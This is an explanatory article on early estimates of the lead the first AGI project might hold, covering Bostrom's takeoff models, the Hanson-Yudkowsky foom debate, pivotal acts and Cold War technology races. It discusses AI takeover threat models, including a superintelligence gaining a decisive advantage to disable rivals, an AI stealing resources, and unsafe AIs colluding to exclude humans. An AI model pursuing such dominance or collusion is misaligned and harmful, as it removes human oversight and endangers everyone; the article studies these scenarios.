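# How far ahead the first AGI project was expected to be, and whether that lead would be decisive

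## What a lead between AGI projects is and why early strategists estimated it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. If several organisations try to build one, the lead is the time between the first success and the second. Between about 2000 and 2022, a few writers on AI strategy tried to estimate this lead. They had no AGI to observe, so they argued from the history of other technologies, from economics, and from conjectures about how an AI might improve itself. They cared about the length of the lead because their plans for making AGI turn out well had to be carried out before a second organisation also built AGI.

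Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, set most of the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on how to make very capable AI safe, tied their strategy most closely to the estimate. The main doubters were the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw less reason to expect one project to pull far ahead of everyone else. All of these people read and answered one another, and Bostrom's book thanks the other three for discussions that helped clarify his thinking. Their figures should therefore not count as independent estimates when they agree.

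### Takeoff

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom measures it from the "human baseline", the abilities of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country, to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. His "crossover" is the point between these levels after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than its builders and everyone else do.

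The crossover is his main reason for expecting progress to speed up. He writes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. After the crossover, the system replaces people as the source of most of this effort, so each gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain. The idea predates Bostrom. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that the statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and that by the early 2000s Yudkowsky was warning that one might take only days or even hours.

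Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and people can do little during it beyond what they prepared beforehand. A moderate one lasts months or years, which is long enough to use existing institutions but too short to build new ones. A slow one lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he didn't rule out a slow one. Later writers use these terms differently. Pimpale calls a takeoff of months to years "slow", while Bostrom would have called it moderate, so it is safer to compare durations than labels.

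How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from how much of the world takes part in it. In a local takeoff, one project goes through the transition alone while the rest of the world fails to keep pace. Hanson's work on economic history, which Bostrom summarises, illustrates the alternative. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 909 years in the farming era and doubles about every 6.3 years in a fully industrial one. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to around two weeks. Even growth that fast could be spread across thousands of firms that trade with and copy one another, with no single project in front.

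### Lead time and capability gap

People use "lead" for two quantities. Lead time is the calendar time between the leading project reaching some capability and the next project reaching it. The capability gap is how much more the leader's system can do than the follower's at a given moment. Either can be large while the other is small.

Suppose Project A starts in month 0 and Project B follows the same path six months behind. Each project gains one point of capability a month for its first twelve months. After that, its AI does much of the research, and the project gains ten points a month.

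| Month | Project A | Project B | Capability gap | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 15 | 42 | 9 | 33 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 72 | 12 | 60 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 132 | 72 | 60 points | 6 months |

B stays exactly six months behind A. In month 12, A's lead equals six months of progress at the old rate, and by month 18 it equals five years of progress at that rate. A gap of six points takes B six months to close while progress is slow, but about eighteen days once it is fast. Someone who compares the two systems on a single day therefore cannot tell how soon the weaker one will catch up.

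The effect is far stronger in Bostrom's own model. He supposes that a system's capability doubles every 18 months while people do the work, and that recalcitrance falls as the system gets stronger. Once the system passes the crossover, its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within about 18 months it has grown a thousandfold. If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, the follower has not quite quadrupled, and the ratio between them is roughly 260 to one. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration, and it reaches infinity at month 18, which no real system could do, so the 260 has no value as a forecast. The model still shows that a lead of fixed length is worth much more if it falls across a period of acceleration.

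Bostrom considers a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and a leader that starts six months ahead of its rival. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, his term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination, and could use it to disable its rival. The timing is right, but the example doesn't support the assumption that a superintelligence could do enough in three months to gain that advantage.

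Both cases also assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others by copying, theft, trade or independent discovery, shortens the lead time. Bostrom treats the speed of diffusion as one of the main factors in how wide the gap can grow.

### Why plans depended on the lead

Bostrom cared about the length of the lead because it affected whether the world after AGI would contain one dominant agent or several. MIRI had a more practical worry. The first project might finish an AGI without yet being sure that it would do what its builders intended, and they would want some months to test and correct it before trusting it with anything important. Meanwhile a second project, perhaps a careless one that would skip the testing, could be close behind. If the first project spent its whole lead on safety, the second would finish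 its own, possibly unsafe, AGI. Finishing the testing in time would not solve the problem either, because a safe AGI in one laboratory does not, merely by existing, stop an unsafe one in another.

The first project needs time to make its system safe and then more time to act, and the plan works only if its lead is longer than the two combined. This explains why a few months more or less seemed so important to people who had no way of measuring any of these three times. MIRI's later estimates of the lead ranged from a few months to two years.

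Yudkowsky and his colleagues called the second step a pivotal act: an action by the builders of the first aligned AGI (one whose goals match what its builders intend) that removes the danger from later AGI projects. The term was broader at first. Its entry on the forum LessWrong defines a pivotal act as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but adds that by late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard" and so either secure a win or make one much more likely. The entry does not count building an AI that proves theorems, because although it might advance mathematics, and mathematics might help safety research, the race would carry on as before.

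In one of the entry's examples, an AI that its builders have kept from modelling human minds in detail can still build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. The operators use the device to copy fifty researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives each copy about 27 years of working time per calendar day. The copies would still have to solve the safety problem, and they might fail, but they would work much faster than their competitors. L stays the same in this example, while S shrinks to almost nothing in calendar time.

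However, faster progress helps the first project only if safety work speeds up too. If people have to do that work at human speed, a six-month lead still gives them only six months of safety work, while the system they are trying to make safe may be changing ten times as fast as before.

Other writers objected to the plan itself. The post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts the goal but argues that many institutions could achieve it together. It says that aiming for this would be safer than one lab planning to do everything alone, because of how labs and militaries would behave towards each other. It admits that the coordination would be very hard. If it could work, though, the length of any one project's lead would matter a good deal less.

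### What would make a lead decisive

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the rest of the world. The *Decisive strategic advantage* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be today. Similarly, a six-month lead might be decisive against rivals who have prepared nothing but matter little otherwise.

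A project could have such an advantage without using it. One that used it fully would create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no one could challenge. The paper already linked singletons to a lead, arguing that an agency that got far enough ahead through a breakthrough in AI could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought a singleton could be useful because it could end arms races, but he also saw a serious risk, since a bad one would leave nobody outside it to correct the mistake.

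Human organisations may well hold back. Bostrom lists reasons why they might, including aversion to risk, uncertainty about the result, and conspirators' fear that a smaller group of them will turn on the rest. Pimpale's definition accounts for this reluctance. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and a plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. A weapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity might then count as such an advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This definition is close to what MIRI meant by being able to carry out a pivotal act. Bostrom's definition is more common and leaves open whether the actor has the will to act.

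Commenters on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like ten thousand times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought this too demanding, since controlling the right small part of the world, such as its armies, might be enough, and an AI could also steal what it did not make. Christiano replied that even a ten-thousandfold gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with large-scale theft. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would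 have been surprised to find the world still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

He also agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would probably give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. They disagreed mostly about how quickly the gap would open, and much less about the effects of a large enough gap.

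Anyone who plans around a lead therefore has to estimate how many months a second project will need to reach the first project's current level, and what would make a lead of that length decisive, given how fast the systems are improving and how ready everyone else is. Bostrom estimated from past technology races that the lag would be a few months to a few years. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing over both questions since 2008, six years before his book came out.

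## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could pull away

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments, and includes contributions from the economist James Miller and from Carl Shulman, who wrote about risks from AI. In the debate, "foom" meant an AI improving itself very quickly.

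Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. Hanson expected the first version to be a whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a scanned human brain, while Yudkowsky expected an AI written by programmers. They disagreed most about how suddenly an AI could become powerful. Hanson thought there was a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 per cent.

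### A team with better tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if understanding the next big technology early were enough to take over the world, Engelbart should have had a decent shot at it. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his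 team dispersed. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled away from the rest of the world, but for different reasons. Engelbart's tools made it easier to write up ideas but did very little to help anyone have them. A user might be 20 per cent more productive overall but only 2 per cent better at inventing the next tool, so the gains would soon run out. Yudkowsky imagined a 50 per cent boost that leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. The team would end up about two-thirds more productive, which is not enough to outpace a world with a thousand times as many people.

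Engelbart's team also got most of its progress from outside, through other people's chips, electricity and science. If a team produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent.

### How an AI project could be different

Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape both of these limits. His argument has four steps.

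1. Until now, the things that do the designing have barely changed while they worked. Natural selection produced cats without becoming much better at selecting, and scientists use the same kind of brain as the first farmers did.
2. An AI that understands its own design could improve the very thing that does the improving. If it is too weak, nothing much happens. Above some level of ability, each improvement makes further improvements easier to find.
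3. The AI does the research itself, so the project no longer has to wait for discoveries from outside. The more of the research and production it takes over, the more of each gain it can put back into its own work.
4. Rivals who have not reached that level, and who cannot copy what the leader has found, fall further behind with every round.

Yudkowsky explained the threshold in the second step by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows if each fission sets off more than one new fission on average, and dies out if it sets off fewer. Fermi's reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out in a pile that looked almost identical. Yudkowsky said the analogy was loose, because an AI can't apply the same improvement to itself twice and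 has to keep finding new ones.

The reactor shows how a small change can have a very large effect, but it doesn't show that AI research has such a threshold. Yudkowsky's evidence for a threshold came from evolution. Evolution did not seem to need exponentially more time for each improvement in the abilities of human brains, and a few million years of separate evolution were enough to put humans far ahead of chimpanzees. He claimed only that progress should speed up, and gave no rate.

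In a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky had already described a first-mover effect, in which the future of life from Earth depends mainly on the first AI to become intelligent enough. He thought a sufficiently powerful AI might need very little time, by human standards, to acquire advanced nanotechnology or some other way of acting quickly on the physical world.

### Leads of a week, a day and fifty minutes

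Yudkowsky gave three lengths of lead in a post of 27 November 2008. All three are illustrations and none is a forecast.

In Yudkowsky's first example, a hundred groups are racing to build microscopic machines that can make anything, including copies of themselves, and one group succeeds a week before the rest. Yudkowsky argued that this lead might not be decisive, even though the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some machines of this kind could spread across the Earth in two days. Someone would still have to design weapons and a means of government, because the ability to self-copy doesn't provide either. That ability would also probably come by degrees, so when one country's machines could make all of their own parts, other countries' machines could make most of theirs. The other countries would also still have their nuclear missiles.

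In the second example, nanotechnology already exists, computers are extremely fast, and several states are racing to produce emulations healthy enough to do research. One state succeeds a day before the others, whose emulations are still having seizures and memory faults. Its emulations think 10,000 times faster than people, so they get a little over a year of working time in the first hour. If they use that time to become ten times faster, they get more than ten years in the second hour.

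In the third example, everyone starts level. One state finds a change that makes its emulations think 50 per cent faster, and no one else has it for fifty minutes. At 10,000 times human speed, fifty minutes is about a year of thinking, so the state gains roughly an extra half-year of research. It might use that to find another improvement or two before anyone else has the first.

These leads are short only in calendar time. In the third example, the leader's advantage comes from its emulations' speed and its ability to rebuild its computers almost at once. Yudkowsky said that if emulations arrived while computers were still slow, and the emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, coming first would bring no special advantage. He also didn't expect the scenario to happen, because he thought someone would first build an unsafe AI on such powerful computers. He accepted that the states might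 trade all their improvements and stay level, but he claimed that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own research and manufacturing.

### Why Hanson expected many projects at similar levels

Hanson expected growth to speed up. He counted four past shifts to faster growth, with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From the last few, he estimated that another shift was likely within a century and would take a few years at most. He estimated that the economy would then double every two weeks, the middle of a range from a week to a month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

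Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would share in the growth. The first movers in past transitions gained leads of very different sizes. The form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every other, and humans gained a vast lead over other animals. The first farmers and the first industrial nations had far smaller leads. Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, dominated much of the world for a time, but it never left other countries as far behind as humans had left chimpanzees.

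Hanson attributed the difference mainly to how easily information leaked. Chimpanzees could not copy early humans' better brains, because useful genes hardly ever cross between species. But people can copy each other by watching a neighbour plant seeds, hiring away a skilled worker, or buying the same machine. Shared standards make copying easier, and trade spreads the gains further, since a firm that does well also enriches its suppliers. Yudkowsky agreed that all of Hanson's factors mattered and added others, including how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more.

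Hanson found it hard to see how the leading brain emulation project could be "much more than a year ahead". Once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. He expected most to fail, but thought the first success would attract enormous investment to the others. He could not imagine many different ways of building an emulation, so he thought the others would not have to start again with a new method.

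The leader would then need many small improvements to make its emulations cheap, and it might take months or years to win regulators' approval and customers' trust. Another team could overtake it at either stage. Hanson accepted that the leader might make trillions of dollars, and that a leading nation might become as dominant as Britain once was. His figure of a year was only a judgement about a technology that nobody had built.

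### Whether the leader would sell

Shulman objected that Hanson's leader would have a better use for its emulations than selling them. It could put them to work on emulation research. He described the feedback with three quantities: *s*, the research done so far; *h*, the computer hardware available; and *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. In any period the project does *h* × *e* worth of new research, and *e* rises as *s* rises:

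rate of growth of *s* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research doubles at regular intervals. If it rises more slowly, growth tails off, and if it rises faster, growth explodes. In the steady case, a project that gets ten times as much hardware will double its research ten times as often. Shulman thought a leader could get that much hardware, most likely because its government would take over the project and give it the nation's computers. The leader could then double its research many times during a lead of a few months.

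Hanson replied that Shulman had misunderstood the economics. If a firm uses an emulation itself, it gives up the rent that someone else would have paid, so its own emulations are not really cheap. Anyone else with money could also pay for research, and Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. These arguments assume that the leader rents out its emulations. If it keeps them all for its own use, rivals cannot hire them however much they borrow. So the dispute depends on whether a leader would sell. Hanson thought the revenue would be too tempting to refuse. Shulman thought that selling would soon destroy a very valuable monopoly, and that no government that understood the stakes would allow it.

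Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about secrecy, though neither had much evidence. Shulman suggested that the leader could scan a few carefully chosen people and copy them by the million, producing a workforce that shared the same aims and kept its secrets. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay so loyal, since twins fight and ideological movements split.

### Where each argument depends on leaks

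Hanson's argument depends heavily on leaks from the leading project to others. By his own figures, an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. A project that grew at that rate for a year while everyone else stood still would be overwhelmingly ahead. Even if Hanson was right that the lead would be no more than a year, he could be wrong that it would be harmless, unless the growth spread to others well within that year. He did expect it to spread. In his account the first emulations are expensive, and fast growth starts only after the technology has gone on sale and many firms are using it. Bostrom later made the comparison between the length of the lead and the length of the takeoff central to his own argument.

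The first two steps of Yudkowsky's argument don't require a local takeoff, since many competing firms could own AIs that improve themselves. For one project to pull away, it must also do most of the relevant work itself and keep the results from its rivals. The table shows what happens if either condition fails.

| | Rivals can quickly copy the gains | Rivals cannot copy the gains |
|---|---|---|
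| **The project depends on outside research and suppliers** | Projects stay at similar levels | The leader has a modest edge, like a firm with a good trade secret |
| **The project does nearly all the work itself** | The lead is worth only what the leader can do before it is copied | The leader pulls away |

Yudkowsky's case for the right-hand column was weaker than his case for the bottom row. He pointed out that people could not install an AI's improved algorithms in their own brains, but Hanson was asking why the improvements would not spread to other AIs. On that question, Yudkowsky argued that AI projects in 2008 used very different designs and shared little, so an improvement to one system might be useless to another. This would stop being true if projects came to use similar designs, and it would not prevent theft, since a rival that stole the whole system would not need to adapt it.

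Hanson's history does not settle the matter either. In two of its transitions the first movers left everyone else behind, and in the other two they didn't. Hanson explained the difference after the fact, by how easily innovations leaked to others. The dispute is over which pair AI belongs with. Yudkowsky also objected that the human part of this record comes from brains running at a single speed, so it might be a poor guide to minds that run a million times faster. Hanson replied that economists had tested their ideas about growth over decades, whereas Yudkowsky's theory was new and did not fit the past very well. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as inventions that changed how people think, but Hanson doubted that writing had caused farming or that scientific thinking alone had caused industry. The Econlib post (2013) that announced the free e-book sided with Hanson. Its author expected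 a superintelligence, if one came at all, to come gradually and in a decentralised way.

Yudkowsky did not think a close race would be safe. If several unsafe AIs reached the same level together and traded improvements, they might agree on a compromise that left no place for people, which would be as bad for humanity as a single unsafe AI pulling ahead.

The two debated again in person in June 2011, and LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a further post by Hanson in 2014. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky still expected the world economy to grow at about 5 per cent a year until AI brought it to a sudden end, without a period of very fast growth first. His main example was still chimpanzees, which he said have perhaps 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work but nothing like 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. He conceded that AI based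 on deep learning had become capable and general much faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson. This matters for the lead because people had produced those gains with more data and computing power, before any AI could redesign itself, and a second project with enough money could do the same. By then MIRI's estimates of the lead were far longer than the day and the fifty minutes in Yudkowsky's 2008 examples.

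## Bostrom's table of technology races in Superintelligence (2014)

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate what happens next, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky had left open. He added the dates when rival countries first built the same weapons and spacecraft, and concluded from them that a leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. He then compared that range with how long a takeoff might last.

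### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Suppose two projects have takeoffs of equal length, and the lead is the time between the starts of their takeoffs. If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the first project reaches superintelligence before the second reaches human level. If it is shorter, the takeoffs overlap by the difference.

| Length of takeoff | Lead of three months | Lead of one year | Lead of four years |
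|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Leader finishes 12 weeks before the rival starts | Leader finishes 51 weeks before the rival starts | Leader finishes almost four years before the rival starts |
| One year | Takeoffs overlap for nine months | Leader finishes just as the rival starts | Leader finishes three years before the rival starts |
| Thirty years | Takeoffs overlap for 29 years and nine months | Takeoffs overlap for 29 years | Takeoffs overlap for 26 years |

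If a takeoff lasts a week, every lead in the table is long enough for the leader to finish before its rival starts. If it lasts thirty years, a four-year lead covers only about 13 per cent of it, leaving the rival 26 years to copy, buy or steal what it lacks. Bostrom drew the same conclusions from his historical range of leads. He thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff together and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. He thought either outcome could easily happen in a moderate takeoff.

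The historical evidence therefore matters most for takeoffs of months to years. Someone who expects a takeoff of days needs to believe only that two projects will not finish in the same week, and that belief needs little support from past technology races.

### How long earlier monopolies lasted

China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years and punished anyone who revealed the method with death. Production may have begun around 3000 BC. Bostrom repeats a story that a Japanese expedition ended the monopoly around AD 300 by capturing silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls, whom it forced to teach the craft, though he warns in a note that the story may be too good to be true. He also cites a genetic estimate that people domesticated the silkworm only about 4,100 years ago, which would still give a monopoly of roughly 2,400 years. He says Byzantium learned the craft in 522,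 but historians usually date the smuggling of eggs there to the early 550s.

Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, but Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century. Wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC but reached the Americas only after Columbus. Secrecy had little to do with the second delay, since people in the Americas already put wheels on toys. They didn't use them for vehicles, probably because they had no good draught animals.

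Bostrom argued that such gaps have shrunk. Farming took thousands of years to spread across the world, industry took hundreds, and information technology took decades. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the same trend more carefully by recording how long 46 major product innovations in the United States were on sale before competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attributed most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some to growing markets.

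Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that they adopted newer ones faster. That is much longer than the lags in Bostrom's table, but it measures when a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before it can make it. For a race between AI developers, the time until a second producer appears is the better comparison. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use had converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

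Part of the reason may be that news of a new technology spreads faster than the knowledge of how to make it. Batson, in *Kindleberger on the loss of technological leadership*, quotes the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who wrote around 1960 that knowing one country could make something might be enough to spur others, and gave the work on atomic energy in Russia, France and Israel as his example. Kindleberger thought that every technical gap was bound to close. Batson agreed in general, but added that it matters a great deal to a company or a country whether a gap closes in five years or in twenty.

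### The six races

Bostrom's main evidence is a table of six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union regarded as strategically important. He lists the year each of ten countries acquired them and gives the lag between first and second place in months. The table below adds the dates of the events behind his figures and the lag under another reasonable definition of each milestone.

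| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's lag | Under another definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | No large change |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months | 9 months, if the Soviet test of August 1953 counts |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | No large change |
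| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, if the astronaut must orbit the Earth |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months | Soviet Union ahead by 15 months, if the first full-range flight counts |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | No large change |

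The lags in Bostrom's table match the dates to within a month or so, though the human spaceflight lag was only 23 days. One entry could mislead a reader who subtracts the years, because he lists the Soviet fusion bomb under 1953 but measures the 36-month lag to a test in 1955. He explains in a note that the 1953 device had some fusion reactions, but the 1955 device was the first Soviet one to get most of its power from fusion.

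The six lags average about 26 months, but three were four months or less and three were three years or more. "A few months to a few years" covers both groups but doesn't show the gap between them. If AI followed this pattern exactly, a project facing a one-year takeoff would have an even chance of finishing before its rival started. The chance would be the same for any takeoff between four months and three years, because none of the six lags falls in that range.

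### How far the races can be trusted as a guide

Bostrom's six cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. The same Soviet rocket, the R-7, was the country's first intercontinental missile, launched the first satellite and, with an extra stage, carried the first person into orbit. The three short lags all come from this contest over large rockets, and the three long lags all come from warheads. The table is closer to two or three races with several milestones in each.

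The lags also depend on which achievement counts as finishing the race, and Bostrom admitted that they are often somewhat arbitrary for this reason. For the fusion bomb, this choice of achievement can even change the winner. The American device of 1952 weighed more than 70 tonnes and was no use as a weapon. The Soviet Union dropped a true fusion bomb from an aircraft in November 1955, and the United States did so in May 1956. Two AGI projects could easily disagree in the same way, each claiming to have come first by its own test.

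Several of the lags in the table reflect how much priority a government gave to being first. The American satellite came four months after the Soviet one, but a US Army team had flown a rocket in 1956 that could probably have reached orbit with a working final stage. The Eisenhower administration had given the job to a different project. Once the Army team got permission in November 1957, it launched a satellite in less than three months. The Soviet Union's 23-day lead in crewed spaceflight may have depended on one engineer's caution, because NASA put off its first crewed flight from March to May 1961 to test the rocket once more. Without the delay, an American might have been the first person in space, if only for a few minutes.

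A rival that is able to do something but has not yet tried will catch up quickly once it has a reason to. This could shorten a lead in AI a good deal if other organisations already had similar staff and computers, but much less if the first project had found a method that nobody else was close to finding.

Spying shortened some of the other lags. The first Soviet fission bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, and Bostrom notes that the laggard often benefited from espionage and public information. The lags can still serve as a guide to AI, since rivals would presumably spy on an AGI project as well. An AGI project's lead might be longer than the figures suggest if it kept its secrets better than these projects did, and might be short if it published its work.

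Another problem is that Bostrom picked technologies that both superpowers eventually acquired, so every race has a second-place finisher. If the table included the Moon race, that entry would have no end date, because the Soviet Union never landed a person there. The third country to acquire a technology also took much longer than the second. France launched a satellite in 1965, eight years after the first, and China sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the first. The two superpowers kept close to each other partly because they were the only countries spending enough to do so.

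Finally, the lags did not shrink over time. The longest is the most recent, which counts against Bostrom's claim that gaps have narrowed. The economists measured ordinary products, which competitors can buy and take apart, whereas governments hide their best weapons. If AI companies sell access to their systems, Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years might be a better starting point than the Cold War races, though it isn't far from the longer lags in the table.

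Bostrom thought that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison to AI, because they need no new physical equipment. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics published its two main ideas in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Their lead of a few years was similar to the other leads, but they made little use of it. Large software projects would be an even closer comparison, but Bostrom could find no clear lags for them, because developers release software in pieces and rival products rarely do exactly the same things.

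### Whether more competitors would make the lead vanish

In a note, Bostrom argues that if the projects' finishing dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), adding competitors narrows the gap between first and second place only slowly. Having dozens of groups try to build an emulation, as Hanson had expected, would therefore not necessarily put second place close behind first.

Suppose the finishing dates have a standard deviation of two years, so that about two-thirds of projects finish within two years of the average. The expected gap between first and second place is then:

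- about 27 months with two projects
- about 16 months with five
- about 13 months with ten
- about 9 months with a hundred.

Multiplying the number of competitors by fifty cuts the expected lead only to a third of its size. Halving the two-year spread would halve all of these leads. The figures are also based on the assumption that the projects don't affect one another. In practice, the other projects would learn from the first success that the technology was possible, and probably something about how to build it. Bostrom doubted that there would be very many serious contenders, since most races for a particular technology have had only a handful.

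Bostrom still expected some gap to remain even under close observation, because some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a rival on the wrong approach might need many months to change course. One commenter in Grace's reading group disagreed, arguing that a government that could watch a rival closely enough to have its code could simply run the code. Years later, another reader replied that the code might depend on particular computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. Neither point gives a reason to expect many months of delay if the stolen system runs on ordinary equipment. Bostrom discussed only monitoring in the main text, but he conceded in a separate note that a self-improving AI could be especially easy to steal, since someone could carry it out on a memory stick.

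He also gave reasons why a project with a large lead might keep it. A follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries once the leader has moved to a different kind of technology, much as a cyclist who drops too far back is no longer sheltered from the wind. The leader might also sabotage its competitors. And an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would have no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe, though people could still leak the project's secrets until AIs are doing its work.

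Government intervention could also end a lead. Bostrom expected a state that saw a takeoff coming to nationalise any promising project on its territory, and perhaps to steal or destroy one abroad. This would be easier if the project were large, since a state could then watch a few well-funded organisations. A small group would be harder to spot, and he thought one might succeed if a self-improving AI needed only a few basic principles. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for such projects.

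### A late burst of growth

So far the comparison treats the whole takeoff as a single period. Bostrom then divided it at the crossover, when the system takes over most of the work of improving itself. He compared two projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap between them grows when the leader reaches the top and starts down the other side.

In his example of a year-long takeoff, a six-month lead was enough because the last stretch took only three months. The general rule is easy to derive. Let *a* be the time from human level to the crossover, *b* the time from the crossover to superintelligence, and *L* the lead. The leader finishes at time *a* + *b*, and the follower reaches the crossover at time *L* + *a*. The leader therefore finishes first whenever

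*L* > *b*

The lead is compared only with the fast final stretch of the takeoff. If that stretch lasts three months, five of Bostrom's six historical lags are long enough, all but the one in human spaceflight. Only three are long enough when compared with a whole takeoff of one year. The same reasoning applies to slow takeoffs. If a takeoff lasts thirty years but most of the growth comes in the last two, a three-year lead lets the first project finish before the follower's growth speeds up.

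This improves on the first comparison, and it makes a single winner more likely than the length of the whole takeoff would suggest. But it depends on a crossover with a fairly sharp change of pace. Bostrom noted that there might be no single crossover point, because the system might overtake the outside researchers on one task after another. Growth would then speed up over a longer period, so *b* would be longer and fewer leads would be long enough.

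Grace pointed out that, in Bostrom's account, most of a system's improvement before the crossover comes from outside the system, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. A rival can read the same papers and buy the same chips, and the leader's lead in months does not turn into a much larger gap in ability.

Whether she is right depends on whose work it is. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into a system into three parts:

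total effort = effort from the system + effort from the project + effort from the rest of the world

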